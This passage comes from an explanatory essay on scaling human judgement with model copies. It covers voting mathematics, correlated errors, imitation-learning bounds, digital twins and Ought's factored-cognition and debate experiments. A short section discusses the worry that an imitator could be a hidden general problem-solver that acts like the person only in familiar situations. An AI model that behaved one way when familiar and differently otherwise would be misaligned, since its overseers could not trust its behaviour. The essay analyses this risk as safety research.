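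Adding two voters to a jury with an odd number of members shows why. The newcomers can change the verdict only if the jury was split by a single vote and both of them side with the minority. A one-vote majority for the right answer is p/(1 − p) times as likely as a one-vote majority for the wrong one. But the newcomers are (p/(1 − p))² times as likely to both vote right as to both vote wrong. They are therefore p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one, and this ratio is greater than 1 exactly when p is above one half.

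If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a jury of three is right 65 percent of the time, a jury of 11 about 75 percent, and a jury of 101 about 98 percent. The jury must be much larger when voters are right only slightly more than half the time. By the standard bound, the number of votes required grows with the inverse square of p − ½, and Aksu estimates that voters who are right 55 percent of the time would need about 1,400 votes to reduce the error rate to one in a thousand.

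With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a large enough vote by being more common than each wrong answer, even without a majority. If 40 percent of copies give the right answer and the others scatter over ten different wrong ones, the right answer will win. It will lose if 45 percent of copies give it and the other 55 percent all make the same mistake.

### Stopping when one answer leads by k votes

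A jury of fixed size casts as many votes on an easy step as on a hard one. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) instead keep asking new copies of a model about a step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. This rule needs fewer votes, and they used it to complete a puzzle of more than a million moves.

To work out how often this succeeds, suppose there are two rival answers and each vote goes to the right one with probability p. Take any run of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, having received w + k votes to the other's w. Now swap every vote. The result is a run of the same length that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The only difference in probability comes from the k extra votes, so the original run is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every w. Since one answer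 is certain to pull k ahead sooner or later, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

When each copy is right 99 percent of the time, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 to 1, so every extra vote of lead divides the error by about 99. These are the chances that a whole chain succeeds:

| Lead required (k) | Error per step | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
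|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 37% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 99.0% | 36% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | practically 100% | 99.99% | 99.0% |

A chain a hundred times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. In general, the chance of an error in a chain of s steps is about s × ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. To keep that chance at a small value δ, the lead k must be about ln(s/δ) divided by ln(p/(1 − p)), which grows only with the logarithm of s.

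The extra computation is also modest. Each vote moves the lead toward the right answer by 2p − 1 on average, so reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. For a million steps with copies that are right 99 percent of the time, that is roughly four votes a step. If the copies were right only 60 percent of the time, the same chain would need a lead of 46 and about 230 votes a step, which is a lot of computation but not an unreasonable amount.

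These savings depend on voting at every step. If each copy instead carried out all 1,000 steps of a task before voting, only one in 23,000 would get everything right, so collecting even a few correct votes would take tens of thousands of complete runs. Meyerson and colleagues show that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps a copy takes between votes. This is a reason to split tasks finely, whether or not one copy could manage the whole task alone. Splitting them this way requires someone to know the steps in advance and to be able to tell when two answers are the same.

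### Correcting again and again

Voting can also go wrong. The copy that reads three answers may misread one, or may adopt the majority's answer and then use it incorrectly. The mathematician John von Neumann studied this problem in lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics*. He asked how to build a reliable machine when every part, including the parts that correct errors, sometimes fails.

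One of von Neumann's basic parts is the "majority organ", which outputs whatever most of its three inputs carry. If one input is permanently off, the output is on only when both of the others are, and if one is permanently on, either of the others is enough to turn it on. With a wiring trick to handle "not", majority organs alone can make up any logical circuit of the kind he studied, so the same part can both compute and correct errors. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, say his solution is redundancy, and that enough of it can make the whole machine reliable even though no single component is. Gács (1986) adds that information stored anywhere in such a machine decays, so the machine has to keep restoring it.

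A simplified version shows how much failure this kind of correction can bear. Picture a large pool of copies, each holding its own version of an intermediate result, and let e be the share of versions that are wrong. In the next round, each new copy reads three versions picked at random, adopts the majority's answer, and spoils it with probability d. Ignoring the small overlap between the two kinds of error, the new share of wrong versions is

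e′ = 3e² − 2e³ + d.

If d = 0.05 and 20 percent of the versions in the pool start out wrong, the share of wrong versions drops to 15 percent after one round, 11 after two and 9 after three, and eventually settles near 6. Without the vote, work would be intact only 36 percent of the time after 20 rounds. If more than about 40 percent of the versions start out wrong, voting can't bring the share back down.

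For larger values of d, the errors cannot settle at a low level. The error level e is steady only when the vote removes as much error, e − 3e² + 2e³, as the round adds. The amount removed rises with e at first, then peaks at about 0.096 when e is about 0.21. If d exceeds 0.096, each round adds more error than any vote of three can remove. With d = 0.12, even a pool that starts with no mistakes is more than half wrong by the eleventh round.

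The exact limit depends on the details. It rises to one sixth if there are only two possible answers and a fresh error always flips a copy's answer, because some errors then turn a wrong majority right. But there is always some limit, and the difference between d = 0.09 and d = 0.10 matters far more over many rounds than in a single one.

Iterated amplification has a similar structure. Each round of distillation introduces some errors into the new model, and the amplified group has to remove at least as many before the next round. Under the recursion, this could continue indefinitely if distillation is good enough. That is too optimistic, because the recursion requires different copies to make different new errors. An error introduced during distillation is in the new model's weights, so every copy has it.

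### How many votes is a correlated vote worth?

Error correlation, r, measures how strongly two copies tend to err together. It is 0 if the copies err independently and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Simple algebra converts r into an effective number of votes.

Score each copy 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single score has variance p(1 − p), which can be called v. The variance of the average of n scores is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of size v, and n(n − 1) covariances of size rv, so the total comes to

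v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent scores has variance v/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

That is the effective number of votes. For r = 0.1, ten votes count as about five, a hundred as about nine, and a thousand as about ten. As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also concludes from the variance that adding agents does not by itself make the majority dependable if the correlation persists.

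The effective number measures only how steady the vote share is, though people sometimes read more into it. Voting can help two models with the same r by quite different amounts. Suppose both are right 80 percent of the time overall. Model A has a 95 percent chance of being right on half the questions and a 65 percent chance on the other half. Model B has an 85 percent chance on nine in ten questions and a 35 percent chance on the rest.

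With unlimited copies, a majority vote of model A gets every question right, because each copy's chance of being right is above one half even on hard questions. A majority vote of model B stops at 90 percent, because most of its copies are wrong on one question in ten. This difference doesn't show up in r, which is about 0.14 for both models. That value makes any number of copies equivalent to at most about seven independent votes, and seven independent voters at 80 percent would be right 97 percent of the time.

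Model A's hard questions bring the copies' accuracy closer to one half, so more votes are needed, but extra votes still help. In Model B, something misleads most copies at once on some questions, and extra votes then make the wrong answer more certain. By Aksu's theorem on shared causes, as the number of votes grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that circumstances common to all the voters have pushed their accuracy below one half.

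### Easy questions and misleading ones

Copies of a single model resemble model B more than they resemble Condorcet's jurors. On any one question, their answers are independent because each copy makes its own random choices. But every copy has the same chance of being right, and that chance varies from question to question. A vote among many copies therefore reveals which answer the model gives most often, and it can't be right more often than that answer is.

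Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a human model answers correctly with probability 0.9 on 70 percent of questions and 0.3 on the other 30 percent. The last column shows what someone would expect if they knew only that a copy is right 72 percent of the time and assumed independent errors.

| Copies voting | Right on the easy 70% | Right on the misleading 30% | Right overall | Expected if errors were independent |
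|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 74.5% | 80.9% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| 13 | almost 100% | 6.2% | 71.9% | 95.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70% | 100% |

A jury of three copies is slightly more accurate than a single copy, and no other jury size does better. Beyond three, accuracy on the easy questions has little room to improve, while accuracy on the misleading ones keeps falling. A jury of thirteen is marginally less accurate than a single copy and uses thirteen times the compute.

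Someone who compares one copy with three, finds a small improvement and recommends using a hundred can easily miss this. The lead-by-k rule doesn't help either. Requiring a lead of two cuts the chance of a right answer on a misleading question from 30 percent to about 16 percent, and a larger lead cuts it further.

Even an easy question can mislead if one sentence in the traffic report's summary is badly worded. Hugh himself might misread that sentence, and then a more faithful imitation of him would misread it just as often. Yang and colleagues describe such cases with a hidden switch that is on for some questions and makes many agents give the same wrong answer. They call the outcome "confabulation consensus".

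Misleading questions also limit long chains. The figures for a million steps assume that the right answer is the most popular one at every step. Suppose that at one step in a thousand, most copies give a wrong answer, and that any wrong step spoils the result. Even if voting removes every other error, a chain of 1,000 steps has a 37 percent chance of avoiding all such steps. The formula pⁿ still applies, but p is now the share of steps at which the model's most common answer is right, and more votes cannot raise it. A better way of splitting the task might raise it, if it turns the misleading steps into ones that a copy usually gets right.

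### The floor under correlated voting

The mixed example has two kinds of question, but several papers from 2026 study a version in which difficulty varies continuously. Each copy's vote depends on a hidden score made up of two normally distributed parts, one shared by all copies and one specific to that copy. The copy errs if its score crosses a threshold. The latent correlation, ρ, is the proportion of the score's variance that comes from the shared part.

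Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, work out what happens to a majority vote in this model as the number of voters grows without limit. The individual parts average out and the shared part remains. If each copy is right with probability p, above one half, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For copies that err 20 percent of the time, the limit is about 0.4 percent at a latent correlation of 0.1, 5 percent at 0.25 and 12 percent at 0.5. As ρ approaches 1, a committee of any fixed size behaves like one agent, whether it requires a majority, unanimity or a single vote in favour.

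The latent correlation ρ differs from the ordinary correlation r. For copies that are right 80 percent of the time, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only about 0.29. Using ρ instead of r in the formula for the effective number of votes therefore makes the committee look weaker than it is. Published figures for "error correlation" may be either ρ or r.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that no rule for combining votes can get below the floor when all the agents are equally accurate and equally correlated, and their errors don't depend on whether the true answer is yes or no. Even the best possible rule, chosen with full knowledge of the pattern of errors, has the same limit as the majority. Li and Hai allow correlation to differ between claims that deserve approval and claims that don't, and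 still find a positive floor for every rule that uses only the votes.

Even unlimited votes reveal only the share of copies that would vote yes. A share of 80 percent might come from a true claim of ordinary difficulty or from an unusually persuasive false claim. More votes measure the share more precisely but don't show which kind of claim produced it.

Near-unanimous support can be evidence against a claim. If errors on bad claims are more strongly correlated than errors on good ones, an overwhelming majority in favour may be more typical of a bad claim that nearly everyone misjudged than of a good claim, which would have drawn a few mistaken objections. Li and Hai show that under these conditions the best rule may be to accept a claim with solid support and reject one with nearly total support.

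The floor depends on the normal distribution, which always leaves some chance that a question is misleading enough to make most copies answer incorrectly. A model like A, whose accuracy never drops below one half, has no floor, but real models are unlikely to meet that condition on every question. The size of the floor depends on how many questions are misleading, which has to be found by testing because a single correlation figure isn't enough to determine it.

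Information that isn't in the votes can reduce the error rate below the floor. A verifier, such as a program that tests the answer, can reject a popular mistake. So can a copy of the model that reads the arguments behind the votes, provided that whatever misled the voters doesn't mislead it too.

A jury also does better when its voters fail on different questions. Suppose we have models of three people, each like the human model in the table, and the questions that mislead one model are unrelated to those that mislead the others. A jury with one copy of each model has fully independent errors and is right 80.9 percent of the time, compared with 74.5 percent for three copies of any one model.

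Turkmen and colleagues prove that if all errors were independent, the best team of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a weaker model can be the better addition if it fails on different questions. Li and Hai measured substantial correlation in practice, even between models from different developers.

Sometimes the copies' errors overlap because the copies read the same material, and that is easier to change. If the summary of the traffic report misleads Hugh's copies, having some of them read the monthly counts instead gives the jury a chance of catching the error, even though every member is still Hugh.

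## What imitation can and cannot pass on

A developer can train a single model on many people instead of putting models of three people on a jury. The combining then happens during training, before anyone arranges copies of the model into a composition. Such a model can sometimes outperform everyone it imitates. A model of one person can also outperform that person, but only by making fewer random mistakes.

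### An imitator that beats its teachers

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as a model scoring higher on average than the best of the experts who produced its training data. The paper's first result describes a case where this is impossible. Suppose that chance decides which of several experts answers each question, and that the model has unlimited data. The model then learns to give each answer as often as the experts give it as a group, so its score is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's score. If three experts are right 50, 60 and 70 percent of the time, the model is right 60 percent of the time.

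A model that imitates several experts can outperform each of them if it doesn't answer in the proportions it learned. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model picks each answer with the probability it learned. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Suppose three chess players each know the best move in two thirds of positions, and exactly one of them blunders in any given position. A model of the three finds the best move two thirds of the time at temperature 1, as each player does, and almost every time near zero.

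Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats the best expert exactly when always choosing the most popular answer does. Often the most popular answer does no better than the best expert. For example, if one expert is always right and the other two give the same wrong answer on 30 percent of questions, the vote is right only 70 percent of the time, and the model would do better to copy the first expert alone.

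Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on about a billion chess games from the website Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below a certain limit, and learned to predict the next character in the written record of moves. None of the models was given a board, the rules or a player's rating. The researchers then rated each model from 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels of strength.

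The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature near zero, while the model with a limit of 1500 did not exceed its limit. The first two therefore beat the best person they imitated, which is the hardest human baseline, using a single run per move.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the model with the 1000 limit, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This is consistent with weak players mostly playing sensible moves but losing because of occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

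Zhang and colleagues suspect that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like a 1500 player with random mistakes added, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. In common positions, players' moves were indeed less varied in the data sets with higher rating limits. Three data sets are too few to settle this, but the failure at 1500 shows that the method can soon stop working as players get better. The researchers also caution that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

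### Three routes past the best teacher

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this first route denoising and add two others, selection and generalization. They tested all three on a large network of facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts, each with their own true and false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about these facts, and the researchers trained a language model on the paragraphs.

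In the denoising test, each expert knew 20 percent of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A model that learned from 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0. About 20 experts agreed on each true answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At temperature 1, the model was hardly better than a single expert.

Selection works even when most people share the same mistake, as long as the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose ten statisticians understand how counting stations work and 90 motorists share one wrong idea about them. If each statistician writes 30 pages and each motorist writes one, 300 of the 390 pages are right. A model trained on all these pages gives the right answer 77 percent of the time, even at temperature 1. It doesn't beat the statisticians on counting stations, but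 over many subjects it can beat every individual, because nobody is an expert on everything.

In the test of selection, a model trained on experts' writing could reach nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew as little as 1 percent of the facts. This required many experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, which real writers don't always do.

Generalization means answering a question that no single expert could answer. One expert might know where a person was born, and another might know which country that town is in. The model correctly answered 34 percent of such two-part questions, compared with 20 percent for shortcuts such as naming the most common answer of the right type. When it wrote the intermediate fact first, it correctly answered more than 60 percent.

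Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the intermediate fact turns generalization into selection, since some expert knows each half. It also splits the question into smaller steps within a single call. The model already knew the individual facts almost perfectly, so it failed mainly at combining them, and splitting the question helped a good deal. But these questions have an obvious split, unlike the problems that critics of factored cognition worry about.

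### What copies of one person inherit

A model of Hugh alone has no other experts to select from, but it can combine things he knows and has never put together, and it can avoid his random mistakes. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can avoid random mistakes when the expert picks an answer at random some of the time and otherwise gives the best one. If there are ten possible answers and he picks at random 60 percent of the time, he is right 46 percent of the time and gives each wrong answer 6 percent of the time. At a low enough temperature, a model of him is nearly always right.

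For short answers, a single run at low temperature gives the same answer as a large vote among copies and takes less computation, so a composition that votes should have to beat that run. Long reasoning is different because temperature acts on one word at a time. Choosing the most likely next word at each point may not lead to the conclusion that most complete runs reach, so voting on conclusions can still help.

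Neither sampling at a low temperature nor taking a vote removes settled misconceptions. Suppose Hugh usually treats any fall in traffic after a new charge as proof that the charge worked. Near temperature zero, a faithful model of him always does the same. Nothing in the recordings of him marks this habit as a mistake, so training preserves it along with his good judgement.

A composition can still help if Hugh has the knowledge to correct himself but doesn't use it. One copy might ask another, "Did traffic also fall in cities without a charge?", and Hugh may well see the point when asked. If he would dismiss the question as irrelevant, so would his copies. Correcting a belief that he would defend under questioning takes outside information, such as from data, a test or another person.

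### Small errors on long tasks

So far we have assumed perfect imitation. A real imitator makes small errors of its own, and on a long task an error can take it into situations its training data never covered. For example, recordings of a good driver show the car near the middle of the lane. An imitator that drifts toward the edge has no examples of how to steer back, so it is likely to drift further.

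*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. If an imitator errs with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert encounters, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, rather than Tε, because after a first mistake it may get every remaining step wrong. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, it would make about five mistakes on average in this worst case, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. Doubling the length of the task would roughly quadruple the worst-case number.

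The formula pⁿ for chains doesn't capture this, because it keeps the chance of success at each step fixed, while here one mistake makes the next more likely.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger. The imitator attempts the task, and the expert then says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The developer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the imitator and repeats the process. The imitator learns how the expert would recover from the mistakes the imitator makes. If the expert would make at most u further mistakes while recovering from a slip, the total grows only as uTε. Ross and colleagues used the method to train programs to steer in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros.

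Asking the expert more questions can't help if the learner can't recover from a single mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid error that grows quadratically with the length of the task, even if the learner can question the expert during training.

The remedy also requires an expert who can judge the situation. A developer can show the real Hugh a muddled set of notes and ask what he would do next, but can't ask him what he would do after 80 years of continuous thought. This gives short-lived copies a clear advantage over fast copies that think for a century.

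### When length stops mattering

For many tasks the quadratic bound is too pessimistic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the penalty for longer tasks disappears under four conditions:

- Training uses the logarithmic loss, the standard measure for language models, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what the expert actually did.
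- The same weights handle every step.
- Some setting of those weights reproduces the expert exactly.
- The score for the whole task stays within a fixed range, however many steps the task has.

The proof is simplest for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. The imitator and the expert face the same situations until their first disagreement, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever is in control. If they disagree in 2 percent of runs, and each run scores between 0 and 1, the imitator's average score is at most 0.02 below the expert's, however badly it behaves after a disagreement. Under the four conditions, the number of recordings needed to reach 2 percent doesn't grow with the length of the task.

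Foster and colleagues also tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using experts trained with reinforcement learning. The imitators fell no further behind the experts on longer tasks than on shorter ones. Results for generating text were similar but less clear-cut.

People don't always do the same thing in the same situation. When an expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed still doesn't depend on the task's length if the score covers the whole task, such as whether Hugh's verdict on the traffic report is right. But halving the gap now takes up to four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. If each step is scored separately, the number of recordings again has to grow with the square of the length.

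The third condition is the hardest to meet, since no current network can reproduce a person exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when this condition fails, errors can grow with the length of the text even if the network could come close to the expert. Training that scores one word at a time may fail to find the best available imitation, and the gap can widen in proportion to the number of words. A method that avoids this exists in theory but takes too much computation to be practical.

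It is also hard to do better than Hugh by removing his random mistakes from a long piece of work, because few long recordings are free of them. If he makes a random mistake in 5 percent of steps, only about one 100-step recording in 170 has no mistakes, and only about one 200-step recording in 28,000. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that matching the error-free version of an expert from recordings alone can take a number of recordings that grows exponentially with the length of the work. The low-temperature result avoids this problem because it assumes unlimited data.

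Asking again helps here too, even though the expert's answers contain mistakes. The learner can stay close to an error-free path by taking its own most likely step each time. Along that path, the expert gives many answers about the same kind of situation, so its random mistakes average out. Sriraman and colleagues show that the amount of questioning then grows only as a fixed power of the length. In their experiments, on sums of 31 numbers and on school mathematics problems, this approach clearly beat learning from recordings when the expert made many mistakes.

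Most of these results concern choices from a fixed list, such as the next word. Errors can be much worse in continuous control, such as moving a robot arm. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that changes to the learning procedure can't prevent errors from growing exponentially in that setting. The proof doesn't cover compositions that work through text, because they choose each word from a fixed list.

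For compositions, all this favours short runs, with real people regularly answering questions that the tree produces. Short runs don't remove the problem entirely, because a copy at the third level reads a question written by a copy at the second. If Hugh would never have asked that question, the third-level copy starts from an unfamiliar input.

### How closely models match people now

The most direct tests compare a person's answers with those of a model of that person, sometimes called a digital twin. In a test described in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), researchers interviewed 1,052 people, built an AI agent from each interview, and had the agents answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. The agents matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80 percent of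 their answers, an agent with that score would match 68 percent.

Allowing for people's inconsistency is reasonable, but the measure can favour a model that varies less than the person does. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 80 percent of the time and "no" otherwise. Two of their own answers agree 68 percent of the time. A model that always says "yes" agrees with them 80 percent of the time, so it scores 118 percent (80 divided by 68). A high score shows that a model predicts someone's usual answers, but not that it reproduces how those answers vary. Survey answers also take only seconds, while HCH depends on how someone works through an unfamiliar problem for 15 minutes.

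Psychology experiments come a little closer to that. Some researchers train language models further on people's recorded choices, as Binz and colleagues (2025) did with Centaur. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such training can make a model choose as people do, and even reproduce patterns familiar from older theories of decision-making. But they doubt that similar choices are enough to show a similar way of thinking.

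Their own experiment shows why. In each game, one of four buttons lights up red 90 percent of the time and the others half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then guesses which one is biased. Forty-six people played 100 games each, and the language models played the same game in text.

People and the best models both guessed correctly about 61 percent of the time. A perfect player would manage about 68 percent. Several models drew conclusions from the evidence at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press. Letting the models reason at length before answering mostly improved their conclusions.

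These were general-purpose models, not trained to imitate the people in the experiment. Still, the weakness would matter in a tree of copies, where Hugh's main job is to decide what to ask. A stand-in that asks poorer sub-questions than Hugh would do worse than him at the top of the tree, even if it matched his overall score on reports.

### Do simulated people vary enough?

A composition of models that imitate different people also depends on how those people differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites earlier work in which models prompted to answer as different people gave distorted distributions of opinion and exaggerated effects. A simulated population can therefore have the wrong spread of opinion even when its average is right.

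The paper's own method adjusts a conventional estimate of how groups answer, without interviews or records of individuals. On opinion surveys, it got the direction of differences between groups right 84 percent of the time. On unseen questions from familiar kinds of surveys, about 4.5 percent of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with about 5.6 percent if every group were given the national result. The model therefore learned something about how groups differ, but ignoring those differences would still achieve most of its accuracy.

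None of these figures measures whether simulated people make the same mistakes. Suppose three digital twins each match their person 85 percent as well as that person matches themselves. Their remaining errors could be unrelated, or they could all come from the same language model filling gaps in the interviews with its usual assumptions. Shared errors seem more likely when one model plays all three people. A jury of twins would then be less diverse than a jury of the real people, and voting would cancel fewer errors. Measuring this would require comparing the twins' mistakes question by question.

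### A predictor need not be a simulated person

A model that predicts Hugh very well may still work differently from him. Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* discusses Yudkowsky's comparison of such a model to an alien actress who predicts what a person will do. She must be smarter than the person to succeed, but performing the role does not make her mind resemble theirs.

The argument depends on the difference between producing behavior and predicting it. A simulation of Hugh can produce one plausible reply in a single run. Training scores the model on the probability it gave to what Hugh actually wrote, which is harder to compute. If Hugh would write a particular reply once in a million times, someone with only the simulation would need millions of runs to estimate that probability. Predicting one word at a time doesn't remove the difficulty, because halfway through a sentence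 Hugh knows what he is thinking, while a predictor has to infer it from the words so far.

Zhang and colleagues found that a chess model's internal representations reflected who was playing as well as who was winning. Knowing a player's skill helps predict their next move, but the game record doesn't include it. The model therefore had to infer the player's skill, a problem the player at the board doesn't face. This shows that a predictor can contain more than a simulation of any one player, though it doesn't make the model dangerous.

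The worry is that training will produce a general problem-solver that happens to be predicting Hugh. It would behave as he does in familiar situations but might not in unfamiliar ones, and a composition would run it in many unfamiliar situations.

Wyeth accepts the argument but thinks it suggests a remedy. If the model's input fully determines a person's next action, one run of a simulation gives both the action and its probability, so prediction is no harder than simulation. He therefore wants to give the model recordings of brain activity, hoping that if the task is easy enough, training will favour a plain simulation over an actress. As the recordings get older, though, the next action becomes less certain and some of the original difficulty returns. His plan therefore depends on the model having become a simulation by then and remaining one.

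Wyeth adds that the model's input must include everything outside Hugh that could affect his next action. If a phone rings in the recording room and the input doesn't show it, the model has to learn to predict both Hugh and phone calls, and it starts to become a model of the world. Wyeth would therefore record people in a carefully constructed environment, though he isn't sure how hard that would be. He would also train the imitator from scratch instead of starting with a large language model, so that if the method failed, the result would probably not start out much smarter than a person.

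Wyeth is less confident than Cohen and Hutter that imitation is safe by default. He suspects it isn't with very large networks, and claims only that some safe way of learning to imitate should exist. He also says the field needs a better theory of how networks generalize, especially when the person they imitate is still learning.

Rare differences between Hugh and his copies matter more in compositions. If one draft in 10,000 is something Hugh would never write, he will almost never see it when he asks one copy for a single draft. But when he searches through 10,000 drafts, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is of this kind, and he will receive it if the copies that score the drafts rate it highest.

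## Experiments with people working as if they were copies

Researchers can use different people in place of copies of Hugh, give each person a few minutes and a small part of a task, and see how well the group does. Because the workers are human, the results don't depend on how good an imitation is. But the workers have different skills and habits, while copies of Hugh would all have the same ones. Ought ran several such experiments from 2018 to 2020 to test the factored cognition hypothesis. Psychologists had meanwhile tried something closer to voting among copies by asking the same person the same question more than once.

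### Ten minutes each

In the autumn of 2018, Ought organised a relay for programmers. The first player received a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs, and had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write some code. A second player, who had not seen the problem or the first player's work, then took over for ten minutes, and the relay continued until the website accepted a player's answer. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are more than 190 million, so the players need to find a way to count them without listing them, then write a program that does it.

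By the end, 103 programmers had volunteered and put in 48 hours of work. They started 40 problems and solved four. In a progress report with slightly lower totals, Ought (2018) counts 281 turns, or about seven per problem.

The organisers estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem like these. The relay used about 12 hours for each problem it solved. This comparison overstates the relay's disadvantage, because 15 of the 40 problems got fewer than five turns, and a single player would have left many of those unfinished in the same time. Some players also couldn't have solved the problems alone.

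On one problem, a chain reached a correct answer in three turns, as fast as a person working alone. On another, a chain took 13 turns to reach an answer that was off by a hundred-millionth and so was wrong. The longest chain had 41 players and lasted almost seven hours, more than four times the highest solo estimate, without reaching a correct answer.

That chain was trying to count "pandigital step numbers". In a step number, neighbouring digits differ by one, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The players' program kept a list of which digits had appeared, but one faulty line marked the first digit of each number as absent, so the program would miss any number whose first digit never appears again. The bug was still there when the last player finished.

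Ten minutes was barely enough to understand the problem and the code, so players had little time to question earlier players' work. The website showed that an answer was wrong but not where the mistake was. A small test would have helped, because exactly one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, and a program with this bug would miss it. Ought lists such checks on parts of a problem among the strategies that seemed useful, along with simplifying the notes for the next player and keeping a list of next steps. Players sometimes spent their whole turn reading a ten-page document. They got further when the notes described a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a programmer can do without knowing what the test is for.

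Copies of one good programmer would have some advantages over these players. They would all be able to solve the problem, and they would find each other's notes and code easier to follow. But they would still have to spend part of every turn catching up. And if the bug came from a misunderstanding that Hugh is prone to, each new copy would be likely to miss it.

### Trees of questions

Ought also tried splitting questions into trees, as in HCH. In seven one-hour online sessions, groups of seven to ten people mostly worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. In most sessions, a participant had about 90 seconds to answer a sub-question or split it further. Ought reports that questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. They finished only a few, but Ought was confident that with practice and more time they could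 learn to answer such questions reliably.

A twelvefold slowdown is worse than the tenfold one that Christiano thought would almost certainly doom a proposal. But the workers were beginners, the tasks hardly needed splitting, and the 90-second limit made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much text a worker could read and write, for example to 400 characters, which also forces people to split the work but leaves them time to think.

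In 2019 Ought switched from splitting up the task of producing an answer to splitting up the task of deciding which of two answers was better. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, among them that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and that producing answers to interesting questions required extremely large trees. In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between two experts' answers to a question about a longer text. One expert was honest and the other was trying to mislead. The judge could ask the experts up to six follow-up questions, and for each one another judge was given the same task.

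These trees also grew, and in an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions over more than two months, and the first judge still had no answer. Ought then had the experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest. Players trying to win mostly found tricks that suited this particular game instead of the good strategies Ought had hoped for, and Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full-time.

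### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next study, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), used arguments of fixed size. An employee read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they judged at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. They then built a case for the claim, whether or not it was true, and a second expert chose quotations from the review to undermine that case.

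The judges never saw the review. At depth 0 they saw only the claim. At depth 1 they also saw a few short quotations for and against it. At depth 2 the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations. A judge saw only one step of this argument, either one subclaim and its quotations or the main claim and the subclaims meant to support it. For each step, at least four people estimated the probability that it was sound.

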